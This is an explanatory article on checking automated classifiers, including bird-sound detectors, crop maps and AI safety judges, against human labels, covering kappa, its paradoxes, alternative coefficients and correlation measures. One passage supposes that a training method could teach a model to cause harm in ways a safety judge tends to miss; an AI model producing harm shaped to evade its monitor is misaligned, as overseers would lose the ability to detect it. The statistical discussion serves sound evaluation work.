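# Checking automated classifiers against human labels when the two agree only moderately

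## How a classifier is checked against people

An automated classifier is a program that assigns items to categories. It might label three seconds of forest sound with a bird species, a pixel in a satellite image with a type of land cover, or a reply written by an AI model as "harmful". Researchers and companies use classifiers because there is far more material than people could label by hand. *Large-scale avian vocalization detection delivers reliable global biodiversity insights* covers 152,376 hours (more than 17 years) of audio from four countries, and its researchers listened to only a subset of the detections.

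The usual way to check how often a classifier's labels are right is to have people label some of the same items and compare the two sets of labels. Agreement is often clearly better than chance but clearly short of good. By the usual convention, agreement is "moderate" when Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, is 0.41 to 0.60. For measurements on a scale, a correlation of about 0.4 to 0.6 is similarly middling.

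### Scores, thresholds and reference labels

Many classifiers give each item a score. The user sets a threshold, and the program flags every item that scores above it. The flag, or its absence, is the automated label.

BirdNET is a free program that recognises more than 6,000 species by sound, most of them birds. It cuts a recording into three-second segments and gives each species it detects a score between 0 and 1. The score is not a probability, despite its range. *Guidelines for appropriate use of BirdNET scores and other detector outputs* (2024) describes it as a unitless number that generally rises with the accuracy of detections, though the relationship varies by species.

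The right threshold depends on which error is worse. A lower threshold catches more real bird calls but also lets in more false detections. *Optimizing BirdNET*, a post from the British Ornithologists' Union, recommends 0.1 to 0.3 for users who want to catch as many calls as possible, and about 0.5 for those who want a reliable list of the species present. Builders of safety classifiers face the same choice. *AILuminate* (2025), an AI risk benchmark from the consortium MLCommons, combines the classifications of several models, and MLCommons prioritized a combination that rarely accepts a rule-breaking reply.

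To check a classifier, people give items a reference label, which the check treats as correct. The items with both an automated label and a reference label form the validation sample, which some papers call a calibration set.

Amorós-Ausina, Schuchmann and colleagues (2024), in *Living Together, Singing Together*, checked BirdNET's detections of three wren species in the Brazilian Pantanal, a wetland where five recorders had run for a year. For each species they drew 450 detections, fifty from each 0.1-wide band of scores above 0.1. An experienced observer listened to every three-second clip, looked at its spectrogram (a picture of the sound's frequencies over time) and noted whether the species was there. Between 72% and 84% of the detections were right, depending on the species. The observer confirmed 61% of detections with scores between 0.1 and 0.5 (366 of 600) and 90.9% of those with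 higher scores (682 of 750). Because the observer heard only clips in which BirdNET had already reported the bird, the check doesn't measure how many songs BirdNET missed.

The classifier used to check AI models is often a language model that reads a reply and labels it harmful or safe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the judge and compared its labels with human labels on 200 replies, half of which the judge had labelled unsafe and half safe. The labels matched on 93% of the replies. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, people had labelled the reply unsafe and the judge had labelled it safe.

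Errors also leaned toward missed harm in a check of Jev, a commercial judge whose score is a probability of harm. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) accepted Jev's verdict when its confidence reached a threshold; less confident verdicts could go to a stronger judge. Using 100 human-labelled items, they set the threshold at 0.93, the lowest value at which at least 95% of the confident verdicts were right. On a larger human-labelled set, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful replies, about one in nine, and confidently flagged no harmless ones. A judge can meet a 95% accuracy target and still miss a sizeable share of the harm, because overall accuracy does not separate missed harm from false alarms.

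### A table of 1,000 items

Suppose people and a classifier label the same 1,000 replies, and people call 100 harmful and 900 harmless. The classifier flags 70 of the 100 and 72 of the 900. It therefore misses 30 replies that people called harmful and flags 72 that they called harmless.

| | People: harmful | People: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags | 70 | 72 | 142 |
| Classifier does not flag | 30 | 828 | 858 |
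| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The basic rates are all fractions of these counts. "Positive" here means harmful.

| Rate | Definition | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | share of all items that are truly positive | 100 / 1,000 | 10% |
| Sensitivity | share of truly positive items that the classifier flags | 70 / 100 | 0.70 |
| Specificity | share of truly negative items that it leaves unflagged | 828 / 900 | 0.92 |
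| Precision | share of flagged items that are truly positive | 70 / 142 | 49% |
| Raw agreement | share of items on which people and classifier agree | (70 + 828) / 1,000 | 89.8% |

The names vary by field. Machine-learning papers usually call sensitivity "recall". Map-makers call sensitivity "producer's accuracy" and precision "user's accuracy", as in *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment* (2024), an article on satellite mapping. Which category counts as positive is also a convention. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) treats correct answers as the positive category, so sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge marks as correct.

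Sensitivity is the share of human-labeled harmful replies that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of human-labeled harmless replies that it leaves unflagged. Precision is the share of flagged replies that people labeled harmful. It can be low even when specificity is high if most replies are harmless. With 100 harmful and 900 harmless replies, a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.92 produces 70 correct flags and 72 false alarms, so about half its flags are wrong.

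Bird detection is a more extreme case of the same arithmetic. In *A global assessment of BirdNET performance*, Funosas, Sebastián-González and colleagues (2026) compared BirdNET with expert annotations of 4,224 one-minute recordings from 67 sites. The chance that BirdNET falsely reported a given absent species in a given three-second window averaged between 0.00003 and 0.00006, depending on the continent, which is a specificity above 0.9999. Precision was only 0.57 to 0.71, because thousands of species are absent from each window and the program could wrongly report any of them. The experts had annotated every call they could identify, so the comparison also measured sensitivity. BirdNET detected between 24% and 52% of those calls, depending on the continent.

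Raw agreement hides all of this, because at 89.8% the invented classifier looks good. A program that never flags anything would agree with people on all 900 harmless replies and score 90%, two items better than the invented classifier, while finding no harm at all. *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment* warns that when one category is much more common, a poor classifier that favours that category looks more accurate than it is.

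In safety research, *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of AI counsellors in mental health, compared a language model's judgments of harm with those of two domain experts. Raw agreement ranged from 77.9% to 86.8%, but Cohen's kappa was between 0.33 and 0.39, below the moderate band. The invented table's kappa of 0.52 happens to match the one *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) reported between its judge and a human annotator on one labelling question. Two humans reached 0.54 on the same question.

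Some checks cannot fill every cell of the table comparing the classifier's labels with people's. *BirdNET can be as good as experts for acoustic bird monitoring* (Fairbairn, Burmeister and colleagues, 2025) compared lists of species from a Munich rooftop and left the cell for correct non-detections empty, because both the experts and the program may have missed a species that was on neither list. Without that cell, specificity and raw agreement cannot be calculated, though precision and sensitivity still can.

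### What "ground truth" refers to

The table treats the human column as correct. Many papers call such a column "ground truth". *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment* regards that phrase as largely a myth, because it implies a perfect description of reality, which few datasets offer. UCGIS's *Ground Verification and Accuracy Assessment*, a reference text on mapping, requires only that the reference be more accurate than the map being tested, though the truth may be unattainable. How to meet that requirement depends on where the reference comes from.

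Some references are physical or field measurements. A surveyor walks to the plot and records what grows there. An ornithologist does a point count, standing at a fixed spot for a set time and noting every bird seen or heard. *A post-processing framework for assessing BirdNET identification accuracy and community composition* (2024) used point counts and found that filtered BirdNET detections gave a similar picture of the bird community. "Ground truth" here is a claim about the place itself. The measurement can be wrong, because instruments drift and birds stay silent during the count, but a better survey would come closer to the truth. The observer's evidence is also separate from the recording that the classifier processed.

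When experts set the reference label by consensus, it instead represents what qualified people conclude when they apply the same rules. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether language models respect norms of research integrity, had three people label about 1,000 replies and used the majority verdict as the reference. The three were unanimous on 88.3% of the replies, so on roughly one in eight the reference label differed from at least one person's. *MHSafeEval* used each expert's own verdicts as well as a stricter reference set, which contained only items that both experts had independently called harmful. The two rules can produce different reference labels from the same annotators, so a classifier may look better or worse depending on which rule its developers chose.

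Which birds can be heard on a recording is a matter of fact, and experts can agree on the wrong answer. Fairbairn and colleagues first counted 14 BirdNET detections of a song thrush as false because neither of two experts had listed the species. They then listened again and found that all 14 were correct. It is harder to establish whether a reply to a distressed user is harmful, because that may depend partly on consequences nobody observes and partly on values, so a panel's agreement may be the best reference available.

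Often the reference is one person's judgement. In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026), a study of the inner workings of language models, one author labelled all 50 items used to check an automated judge and agreed with it on 39. The bird studies also rely on single labellers, but on a far larger scale. Funosas and colleagues had about 89,000 annotated calls, with a single observer annotating each site. Even if the labeller is an excellent local ornithologist, the labels establish only what that person decided, whether with a particular rubric or by ear. Without a second labeller, nobody can tell how often another competent person would have disagreed.

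The meaning of the 30 missed replies in the invented table therefore depends on where the human labels came from. The replies could be ones that led to actual injury, ones that a panel condemned, or ones that a single annotator marked on one occasion, and the sensitivity would be 0.70 in every case. Lee, Zeng and colleagues state the usual assumption explicitly. They suppose that human disagreement is absent or that a fixed procedure has resolved it, and then treat the human verdict as the truth. The formulas in the table depend on the same assumption.

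### What the labels are for

People use automated labels to judge a single item, to estimate how common something is, and to compare groups. Moderate agreement with human labels affects each use differently, so a classifier that is unsuitable for one may still be adequate for another.

Trusting a single label means acting on it, as when a filter withholds a reply because a classifier flagged it, or a conservation officer drives to a remote site because a detector reported a threatened species. The confidence threshold for Jev also relies on single labels, because no stronger judge checks a reply that the first judge has confidently passed.

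A laboratory may want to estimate a rate for a whole collection, such as the share of a model's replies that are harmful, without needing to know which ones are. The equivalent in ecology is call density, the share of time windows that contain a species' call. *All thresholds barred* (2024) points out that call density differs from the share of windows that score above the threshold, because false alarms raise that share and missed calls lower it by amounts the user does not know. In the invented table, the classifier flags 14.2% of the replies, while people call 10% harmful.

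Some comparisons are between two such rates, from two forests, two AI models, or one model before and after safety training. A difference between the rates can have more than one source. *All thresholds barred* gives the example of a territorial bird that uses easily recognised calls near its nest and other calls farther away. A detector will then report more birds at the nesting site than at a site farther away, even if the birds call equally often at both. For language models, Lee, Zeng and colleagues warn that a reported improvement may come from the judge's errors rather than from a better model.

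*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* compares training methods using a judge that mostly errs by missing harm. The paper argues that the harmful-reply rates are therefore somewhat too low for every method, and that the true gap between the methods is, if anything, larger than the reported one. This holds if the judge misses about the same proportion of harmful replies from each method. If one method taught its model to cause harm in ways the judge tends to miss, the true gap could be smaller than reported or even reversed, and an overall agreement of 93% would not reveal it.

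## Chance-corrected agreement and what "moderate" means

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, discounts the kind of agreement that even a program that never flags anything would reach on mostly harmless replies. It compares the agreement that two labellers reach with the agreement they would reach if each used the categories as often as now but their labels had nothing to do with each other:

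kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the invented table, people call 10% of the replies harmful and the classifier flags 14.2%. If the two sets of labels were unrelated, both would mark a reply as harmful 0.10 × 0.142 = 1.4% of the time, and both would mark it as harmless 0.90 × 0.858 = 77.2% of the time. The expected agreement is the sum, 0.786. The observed agreement is 0.898, so

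kappa = (0.898 − 0.786) / (1 − 0.786) = 0.52

Agreement expected by chance is 21.4 percentage points short of perfect. The classifier gains 11.2 of those points, so its kappa is 11.2/21.4, or about 0.52. For the program that never flags, observed and expected agreement are both 0.90, so kappa is 0. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and negative when labellers agree less often than expected by chance. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* shows algebraically that kappa is always lower than raw agreement unless agreement is perfect.

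The formula treats the two labellers alike and takes neither as correct. Suppose the classifier had missed 72 harmful replies and raised 30 false alarms, instead of missing 30 and raising 72. Kappa would still be 0.52, but sensitivity would fall from 0.70 to 0.49 and precision would rise from 49% to 70%. Someone who wants to catch harm would therefore prefer the original classifier, while someone who wants few false alarms would prefer the altered one.

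### Where the word "moderate" comes from

The usual labels for kappa come from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. They called agreement "poor" when kappa is negative, "slight" from 0 to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80 and "almost perfect" above that.

Landis and Koch, both biostatisticians, used an example about diagnosing multiple sclerosis. Two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, had each reviewed the same patient records and sorted the patients into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. They chose the same class for 64 of 149 Winnipeg patients (kappa = 0.21) and 33 of 69 New Orleans patients (kappa = 0.30). Landis and Koch used the labels to describe such values consistently. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks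 for discussing that one example. They did not base the divisions on the harm from wrong diagnoses or on any other consequence of disagreement.

A kappa of 0.52 is therefore "moderate" by a convention that doesn't consider what the labels are for. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* says that what counts as good agreement depends on how the assessment will be used. Critics in health research have objected that a scale on which 0.41 might pass as acceptable is too lenient. Pérez, Díaz and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Literature Reviews in Software Engineering*, set a much higher threshold for two researchers selecting papers for a review. Both should judge the same papers and refine their criteria until kappa exceeds 0.8 before they split the remaining papers between them. The high threshold makes sense because nobody checks either researcher's decisions after the split.

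Other scales use different cutoffs. One by the statistician Joseph Fleiss has a single band, labelled "intermediate to good", that runs from 0.40 to 0.75. *Benchmarking Inter-Rater Reliability Coefficients*, a textbook chapter, accepts the Landis and Koch scale but rejects Fleiss's, arguing that one label should not cover both 0.75, which many people might accept, and 0.40, which very few would. Its main criticism is that users of every scale look up the estimate and ignore its margin of error.

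### How precisely a small sample fixes kappa

A validation sample gives only an estimate of the kappa that the full collection would give. A simple approximation to its standard error, with n the number of items, is

standard error = √(observed agreement × (1 − observed agreement) / n) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose a laboratory labels 200 replies, a common size for such checks, and finds the same proportions as in the invented table. The standard error of kappa is √(0.898 × 0.102 / 200) / 0.214, or about 0.10. The 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from about 0.33 to 0.72, which includes "fair", "moderate" and "substantial" agreement. At 10% prevalence, a sample of 200 contains only 20 harmful replies, so changing the classifier's label on two or three of them changes kappa noticeably. With all 1,000 replies, the interval narrows to 0.43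 to 0.61, which is still about as wide as the moderate band.

According to *Benchmarking Inter-Rater Reliability Coefficients*, a coefficient of 0.50 is "moderate" on every known scale, but in a check with only ten items, two labellers and two categories, it is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The chapter's simulation also showed that, under the usual practice, agreement between labels assigned at random could be rated "excellent".

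The chapter proposes a stricter rule. The user calculates the probability that the true coefficient lies in each band, adds these probabilities from the top band down, and reports the first band at which the total exceeds 95%. For the 200 replies, the total for "moderate" or better is a little under 90%, so the user must report "fair", one band lower. With 1,000 replies, that total exceeds 99%, so the user can report "moderate".

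### The same classifier at different prevalences

A larger sample reduces sampling error, but kappa still depends on how common the positive category is. In the next table, the invented classifier's sensitivity stays at 0.70 and its specificity at 0.92, and only the share of harmful replies changes.

| Prevalence | Raw agreement | Expected agreement | Kappa | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 81.0% | 50.0% | 0.62 | 90% |
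| 10% | 89.8% | 78.6% | 0.52 | 49% |
| 1% | 91.8% | 90.6% | 0.13 | 8% |

The classifier recognises harmful replies and passes harmless ones equally well in all three rows. But on the Landis and Koch scale, its agreement with people is "substantial" in the first row, "moderate" in the second and "slight" in the third. Raw agreement rises from row to row as kappa falls.

Two kappas are comparable only if their samples contain similar shares of positive items. A safety judge with a kappa of 0.62 on a sample where half the replies are harmful may be no better than one with a kappa of 0.52 on a sample where harm is rarer. A developer also cannot assume that the first judge's kappa will still be 0.62 on live traffic in which one reply in a hundred is harmful.

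The fall in kappa reflects a real drop in the share of flags that are right, which the last column shows is only 8% at 1% prevalence. But kappa cannot distinguish a classifier that makes many mistakes from a good one applied to a rare category.

### Two paradoxes

In 1990 Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described two paradoxes of kappa. The better-known one is that labellers can agree on nearly everything and still have a low kappa. This happens when one category dominates, because the agreement expected by chance is then so high that observed agreement can't exceed it by much.

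Pérez and colleagues encountered this in their own work. Two of them screened the same ten papers. Both accepted one, both rejected seven, and each accepted one that the other rejected. They agreed on 80% of the papers, but because both rejected most of them, expected agreement was 68% and kappa was only 0.375. (With ten papers, the margin of error is so wide that the value could easily be zero.) Pérez and colleagues also give formulas, from the statisticians Lantz and Nebenzahl, for the lowest and highest kappa that a given raw agreement allows. At the invented table's 89.8%, kappa could be between −0.05 and 0.80, depending on how the agreements and disagreements are distributed across the four cells.

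Feinstein and Cicchetti's other paradox is that kappa can be higher when labellers differ more in how often they use a category. Suppose two people agree on 600 of 1,000 replies, calling 300 harmful and 300 harmless. If their 400 disagreements split evenly, each person calls 500 replies harmful, expected agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.20. Now suppose the same person says "harmful" in all 400 disagreements. That person calls 700 replies harmful and the other calls 300. Expected agreement drops to 42%, because people whose rates differ this much would agree less often by chance, and kappa rises to 0.31 even though the two still agree on 600 replies.

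This matters for automated classifiers because their errors are often mostly of one kind, as when a judge mostly misses harm that people mark. In the invented table the effect is small. If all 102 errors were false alarms, and the judge and people still agreed that the same 70 replies were harmful, kappa would be 0.53 instead of 0.52.

### The proposed remedies

Statisticians have proposed other coefficients that change the expected agreement or measure disagreement instead.

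With two categories, prevalence-adjusted kappa fixes the expected agreement at 50% whatever the data, so it equals twice the raw agreement minus one. For the invented table, that is 2 × 0.898 − 1 = 0.80. This contains no information beyond raw agreement, because it only rescales it so that 50% becomes 0 and 100% becomes 1.

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, introduced a coefficient called AC1 as a more stable answer to the paradoxes. For two categories, let q be the average share of items that the two labellers call positive. In the invented table q is (0.10 + 0.142) / 2 = 0.121. AC1 takes 2q(1 − q), here 0.213, as the expected agreement and puts it into the same formula as kappa:

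AC1 = (0.898 − 0.213) / (1 − 0.213) = 0.87

Krippendorff's alpha compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. The expected figure is how often two labels drawn at random from both sides' pooled labels would differ. In the invented table, 242 of the 2,000 pooled labels are "harmful", so a random pair would differ 21.3% of the time. Alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, or 1 − 0.102 / 0.213 = 0.52. Researchers value alpha because it can handle any number of labellers, missing labels and ordered scales. With two labellers and a large sample, it is usually close to kappa and depends on prevalence in much the same way, so it does not remove the paradox.

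Alpha uses 0.213 as the disagreement that chance would produce, while AC1 uses the same quantity as its estimate of the agreement that chance would produce. Vach and Gerke identify this as the fundamental difference between AC1 and kappa. For a fixed raw agreement, kappa falls as one category becomes rarer, while AC1 rises. AC1 can also be well above zero when the labels are unrelated. Two labellers who each flag a random 10% of replies agree on 82% of them, which gives a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.78. Vach and Gerke conclude that AC1 is not a substitute for kappa and that nobody should apply the Landis and Koch labels to it.

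A coefficient for judging classifiers should give a lower score to a program that never flags anything than to one that finds 70 of 100 harmful replies, so the program that never flags anything is a useful test of a coefficient.

| Statistic | Invented classifier | Program that never flags |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.898 | 0.900 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 0.80 | 0.80 |
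| Gwet's AC1 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.52 | −0.05 |

AC1 is higher for the useless program than for the working one, and prevalence-adjusted kappa is the same for both to two decimal places. Only kappa and alpha show that the useless program detects nothing. AC1 also rises as harm becomes rarer, when it should fall. For the invented classifier, it is 0.62 at 50% prevalence, 0.87 at 10% and 0.91 at 1%, where 92% of the flags are false alarms.

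Some researchers still use AC1. Wongpakaran and colleagues, in *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (2013), had nine raters assess 67 patients for personality disorders. They recommended AC1 because they found it more stable than kappa and less affected by prevalence. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (Young, Gabtraupov and colleagues, 2026) reports both AC1 and kappa. Two raters scored the same 20 AI models for satellite data on a list of features, and on several features nearly every model got the same score. The raters agreed on 93% of their scores overall. For the yes-or-no features, kappa was 0.92 and AC1 was 0.95, so the choice of coefficient made no practical difference.

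Both studies compared human raters with one another, and neither tested how well the raters could find a rare category. In that setting, it can be reasonable to use a coefficient that does not drop sharply when everyone gives the same obvious answer. A safety classifier is usually meant to find the rare category, so a coefficient that stays high when the classifier finds nothing is of little use for evaluating it.

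### Whether a low kappa in a uniform sample is a mistake

The choice between coefficients depends on how to estimate chance agreement, which is disputed. Moons and Vandervieren (2023) summarise both sides in *Measuring Agreement Among Several Raters Classifying Subjects into One-or-More (Hierarchical) Nominal Categories*. Gwet objects that kappa calculates expected agreement from every label, as though the labellers had assigned all of them at random. If two doctors both find 95 of 100 patients healthy, they have presumably examined the patients rather than guessed, so a formula that attributes most of their agreement to chance understates how far they agree beyond chance.

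Helena Kraemer and colleagues took the opposing view in a 2002 paper, arguing that high reliability is very hard to achieve with any measure when the population is very homogeneous. On this view, a low kappa in a homogeneous sample is correct. If nearly all the patients are healthy, the doctors have had almost no chance to show that they can tell the sick from the healthy, and their agreement on the healthy patients isn't evidence that they can.

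The two sides are partly answering different questions. Gwet asks how far labellers agree on the items they saw, while Kraemer asks whether they can distinguish the categories. Someone checking a classifier against people nearly always needs to know the latter, which favours Kraemer's reading. But her reading also implies that a kappa near zero in a very uniform sample doesn't prove the labellers are poor, because the sample may just have been uninformative.

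In *Code as a Weapon*, for example, Young and Moody (2026) had five language models judge whether each of 6,675 prompts asked for working code or for knowledge. The prompts came from eight collections written to test whether AI models refuse malicious requests. In RedCode, a collection of 160 prompts, all five judges labelled 100 prompts "code", and four of the five did so for the other 60. Pairs of judges agreed 85% of the time on average. "Knowledge" made up 7.5% of the votes (60 of 800), and judges voting at random in those proportions would agree 86.1% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a version of the statistic for more than two labellers, was therefore slightly negative, at −0.08. In three other collections where nearly every prompt asked for code, kappa was between −0.02 and −0.01, even though agreement was between 92% and 99%.

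Young and Moody recommend reporting raw agreement for these four collections and treating kappa as uninformative. But raw agreement can overstate a judge's ability, since a judge that answered "code" to everything would match the majority on all 160 RedCode prompts. More convincing evidence comes from three collections that mixed both kinds of prompt, where the same five judges reached kappas of 0.66, 0.77 and 0.91. The judges can evidently tell the categories apart when both are present, so the near-zero kappas reflect the lopsided collections more than the judges' ability.

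Critics in remote sensing reject correcting for chance when checking a map. Robert Pontius and Marco Millones (2011), in *Death to Kappa*, called for map-makers to abandon the statistic, and Giles Foody (2020) argued that it is unsuitable for assessing or comparing the accuracy of maps. They argue partly that a correctly labelled pixel is correct however it got its label. A map user needs to know how often the map is wrong and in which direction, and comparing it with an imaginary map of random labels doesn't help with that. Foody also stressed that kappa values from different maps are hard to compare because kappa depends on prevalence.

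Pontius and Millones proposed dividing the disagreement into two parts. Quantity disagreement is the difference between the totals. In the invented table, the classifier flags 142 replies and people call 100 harmful, so quantity disagreement is 42 replies, or 4.2%. The other 6.0% is allocation disagreement, made up of 30 missed replies and 30 false alarms that cancel out in the totals. Only the 4.2% affects someone who just needs the share of harmful replies, but all 10.2% affects someone who acts on individual flags. Kappa does not separate the two parts. The remote-sensing critics and Gwet agree that kappa is flawed, but the critics would replace it with a plain account of the errors rather than another chance-corrected coefficient.

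### A wheat map with a kappa of 0.19

The paradox can also be used to excuse a poor result, and it takes some arithmetic to tell a real case of the paradox from a classifier that did badly. Agharia and Gupta (2026), in *A Dual-Track Curation-and-Classification Framework for Resolving Ground-Truth Label Noise*, mapped wheat in the Patiala district of Punjab, India, during the winter season of 2021–22. Their classifier used thirteen satellite readings of how green each pixel was between October and April. They trained it on 679 carefully selected points, ran it on all 36 million pixels in the district, and compared the result with a government map of wheat fields.

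Precision was 86.3% and sensitivity 71.1%, giving an F1 score (their harmonic mean) of 0.78. Kappa was only 0.188, or "slight". Agharia and Gupta deny that this shows weak performance. They point to the paradox, since wheat covers most of the district and the agreement expected by chance is about 0.60. They concede that prevalence doesn't fully explain the low kappa, because the classifier also makes real errors on land without wheat.

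The published figures are enough to rebuild the table. The government map marks 80.6% of the district as wheat, and the classifier marks 66.4%. Multiplying the map's share by the classifier's sensitivity gives the share of the district that both mark as wheat, and the other cells follow by subtraction.

| Share of the district | Map: wheat | Map: not wheat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier: wheat | 57.3% | 9.1% | 66.4% |
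| Classifier: not wheat | 23.3% | 10.3% | 33.6% |
| Total | 80.6% | 19.4% | 100% |

The rebuilt cells match the areas that Agharia and Gupta report, about 84,600 hectares of missed wheat and 32,900 hectares of false alarms in a district of roughly 362,600 hectares. They also reproduce the kappa of 0.19 and the published accuracy of 67.6%.

A map that labelled the entire district as wheat would have been 80.6% accurate, 13 points better than the classifier, with an F1 score of 0.89 against the classifier's 0.78. Its precision would also have been 80.6%, not far below the classifier's 86.3%. High precision and F1 are easy to achieve when four fifths of the land is wheat, so they are not evidence that kappa is misleading here. Raw agreement is also poor in this case, whereas in the classic form of the paradox it is high and only kappa is low.

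Agharia and Gupta also removed the effect of prevalence by drawing 250,000 pixels that the government map marks as wheat and 250,000 that it doesn't, so that expected agreement was exactly 50%. The wheat classifier's kappa rose only from 0.19 to 0.24 on this balanced sample, whereas kappa for Young and Moody's judges rose from about zero to between 0.66 and 0.91 when the categories were mixed. Prevalence accounts for the wheat classifier's small increase, and the rest of its shortfall comes from disagreement with the map.

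The classifier's kappa is only 0.19 mainly because its specificity is low. It leaves unflagged only 53% of the land that the map records as not wheat, which is little better than a coin toss. The invented safety classifier has almost the same sensitivity, 0.70, but a specificity of 0.92, and its kappa would be 0.43 if 80.6% of its items were positive. At the same prevalence, a classifier that got 95% of each category right would have a kappa of 0.85, so a dominant category does not by itself reduce kappa to 0.19.

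A better defence is that the government map may be wrong. Agharia and Gupta show that it contains 25% more wheat than the official crop statistics, while the classifier's total is only 3% above them. Suppose the official figure is exact, the map's only fault is about 58,700 hectares of surplus wheat, and the classifier labelled all of that surplus as not wheat. Counting those hectares as correct rejections instead of missed wheat would raise accuracy to 84% and kappa to 0.64. This is the most favourable case under those assumptions, and the study has no random sample of field checks to show whether it holds. Agharia and Gupta acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of the disagreement comes from the classifier's errors and how much from the map's. They also caution that the close match in total area is not evidence that individual pixels are right.

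### What to report alongside kappa

A report on a check should print the full table, with the number of items in each cell, because readers can calculate every statistic in this section from the four counts but can't recover the counts from kappa alone. The table matters even more when there are more than two categories, because a judge can have a moderate kappa without ever using one of them. It also lets readers compare the judge with the simplest baseline, a program that gives every item the most common label.

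The two error rates should appear separately, each with a confidence interval. For the 1,000 invented replies, sensitivity is 0.70 with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 0.78, and specificity is 0.92 with an interval of 0.90 to 0.94. Sensitivity is less certain because only 100 of the replies are harmful. In a sample of 200 with the same proportions, 20 replies would be harmful and the interval for sensitivity would run from 0.48 to 0.85, which is too wide to show whether the classifier misses half of the harmful replies or a sixth of them.

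Kappa can accompany these figures as a summary, with its own interval and the prevalence in the sample. Lantz and Nebenzahl, as cited by Pérez and colleagues, recommend also reporting raw agreement and measures of how unevenly the agreements and disagreements are distributed. They also suggest drawing a sample with balanced categories. A balanced sample makes kappa easier to interpret, but the precision and raw agreement measured on it no longer describe the collection it came from. If two people have labelled each item, the kappa between them is a more useful benchmark for the classifier than the word "moderate", provided both kappas come from the same items.

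## Agreement between detection scores and field measurements

Kappa measures agreement on categories, but many checks compare quantities. A researcher may compare the number of times a recorder detected a species at each site with the number of birds an observer counted there, or an automated judge's severity scores for harmful replies with a person's scores. Two quantities can rise and fall together without being equal, so statisticians measure correlation and agreement separately.

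### Correlation and agreement

Suppose an observer counts 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 birds at five sites, and a detector gives those sites scores of 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20, always twice the count.

Pearson's correlation, r, measures how closely the pairs follow a straight line:

r = covariance of score and count / (standard deviation of score × standard deviation of count)

The covariance is 16 and the standard deviations are 5.66 and 2.83, so r is 1, the highest possible value. Points on any rising straight line have an r of 1, whatever the slope, so r does not show that every score is double the count.

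Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to ranks instead of values. It is also 1 here, because both methods put the five sites in the same order. It would stay at 1 if the detections levelled off at crowded sites, where calls overlap, as long as the order of the sites stayed the same.

Raw detection counts can also rank species badly wrong. In Fairbairn and colleagues' Munich recordings, BirdNET detected the robin most often (2,890 detections), followed by the blackbird (1,820), great tit (1,264) and short-toed treecreeper (1,037). Experts who listened to the same recordings identified 527 robin calls, 1,078 blackbird, 798 great tit and 2,894 treecreeper. Spearman's correlation across these four species is −0.8. Four species picked for their high BirdNET counts cannot represent all the others, but they show that raw detections are a poor guide to which species calls most. Dropping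 every detection with a score of 0.3 or below would still have left about 1,070 robin detections, twice the experts' count.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variance in all the measurements that comes from real differences between sites. For the five invented sites, a standard analysis of variance attributes 20 units of variance to the sites, 17 to the detector's higher average and 5 to what remains. There are two common versions:

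ICC for agreement = 20 / (20 + 17 + 5) = 0.48

ICC for consistency = 20 / (20 + 5) = 0.80

The consistency version ignores the difference in averages, because a detector that always counts three birds too many still gets the differences between sites right. The consistency ICC is below 1 here because the invented detector's overcount grows with the count. Researchers sometimes report an ICC without naming the version, which in this example could hide a difference of 0.32 between versions.

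Lin's concordance coefficient, named after the statistician Lawrence Lin, measures how close the pairs are to being equal:

concordance = 2 × covariance / (variance of score + variance of count + squared difference in means)

For the five sites this is 32 / (8 + 32 + 36) = 0.42. It reaches 1 only if every score equals its count.

The statisticians Martin Bland and Douglas Altman proposed a method that expresses agreement in the units of the measurement. The user calculates the difference between the methods at each site, here 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, then the mean (6) and standard deviation (3.2) of those differences. The limits of agreement are 1.96 standard deviations either side of the mean, from −0.2 to 12.2 birds. If the differences follow a normal distribution, about 95% of them fall between the limits. Bland and Altman also plot each difference against the average of the two measurements.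 In this example the points form a rising straight line because the gap is proportional to the size of the measurements, so a single pair of limits describes it poorly.

| Statistic | Question | Value when the score is twice the count |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson's correlation | Do the pairs follow a straight line? | 1.00 |
| Spearman's correlation | Are the sites in the same order? | 1.00 |
| ICC for consistency | How much of the variance is between sites, ignoring any difference in averages? | 0.80 |
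| ICC for agreement | How much of it is between sites if a difference in averages counts as error? | 0.48 |
| Lin's concordance | How close are the pairs to being equal? | 0.42 |
| Limits of agreement | Within what range do most differences lie? | −0.2 to 12.2 birds |

The number of calls at a site need not equal the number of birds, so correlation is usually a fairer test of a detector than exact agreement. If the user knows that there are always two calls per bird, halving the call counts makes the agreement perfect. Severity scores can be compared directly because the automated judge and people use the same scale. A judge that rates every reply one point higher than people do has a correlation of 1 with them, but a filter that withholds replies the judge rates 4 or more will also withhold those that people rated 3.

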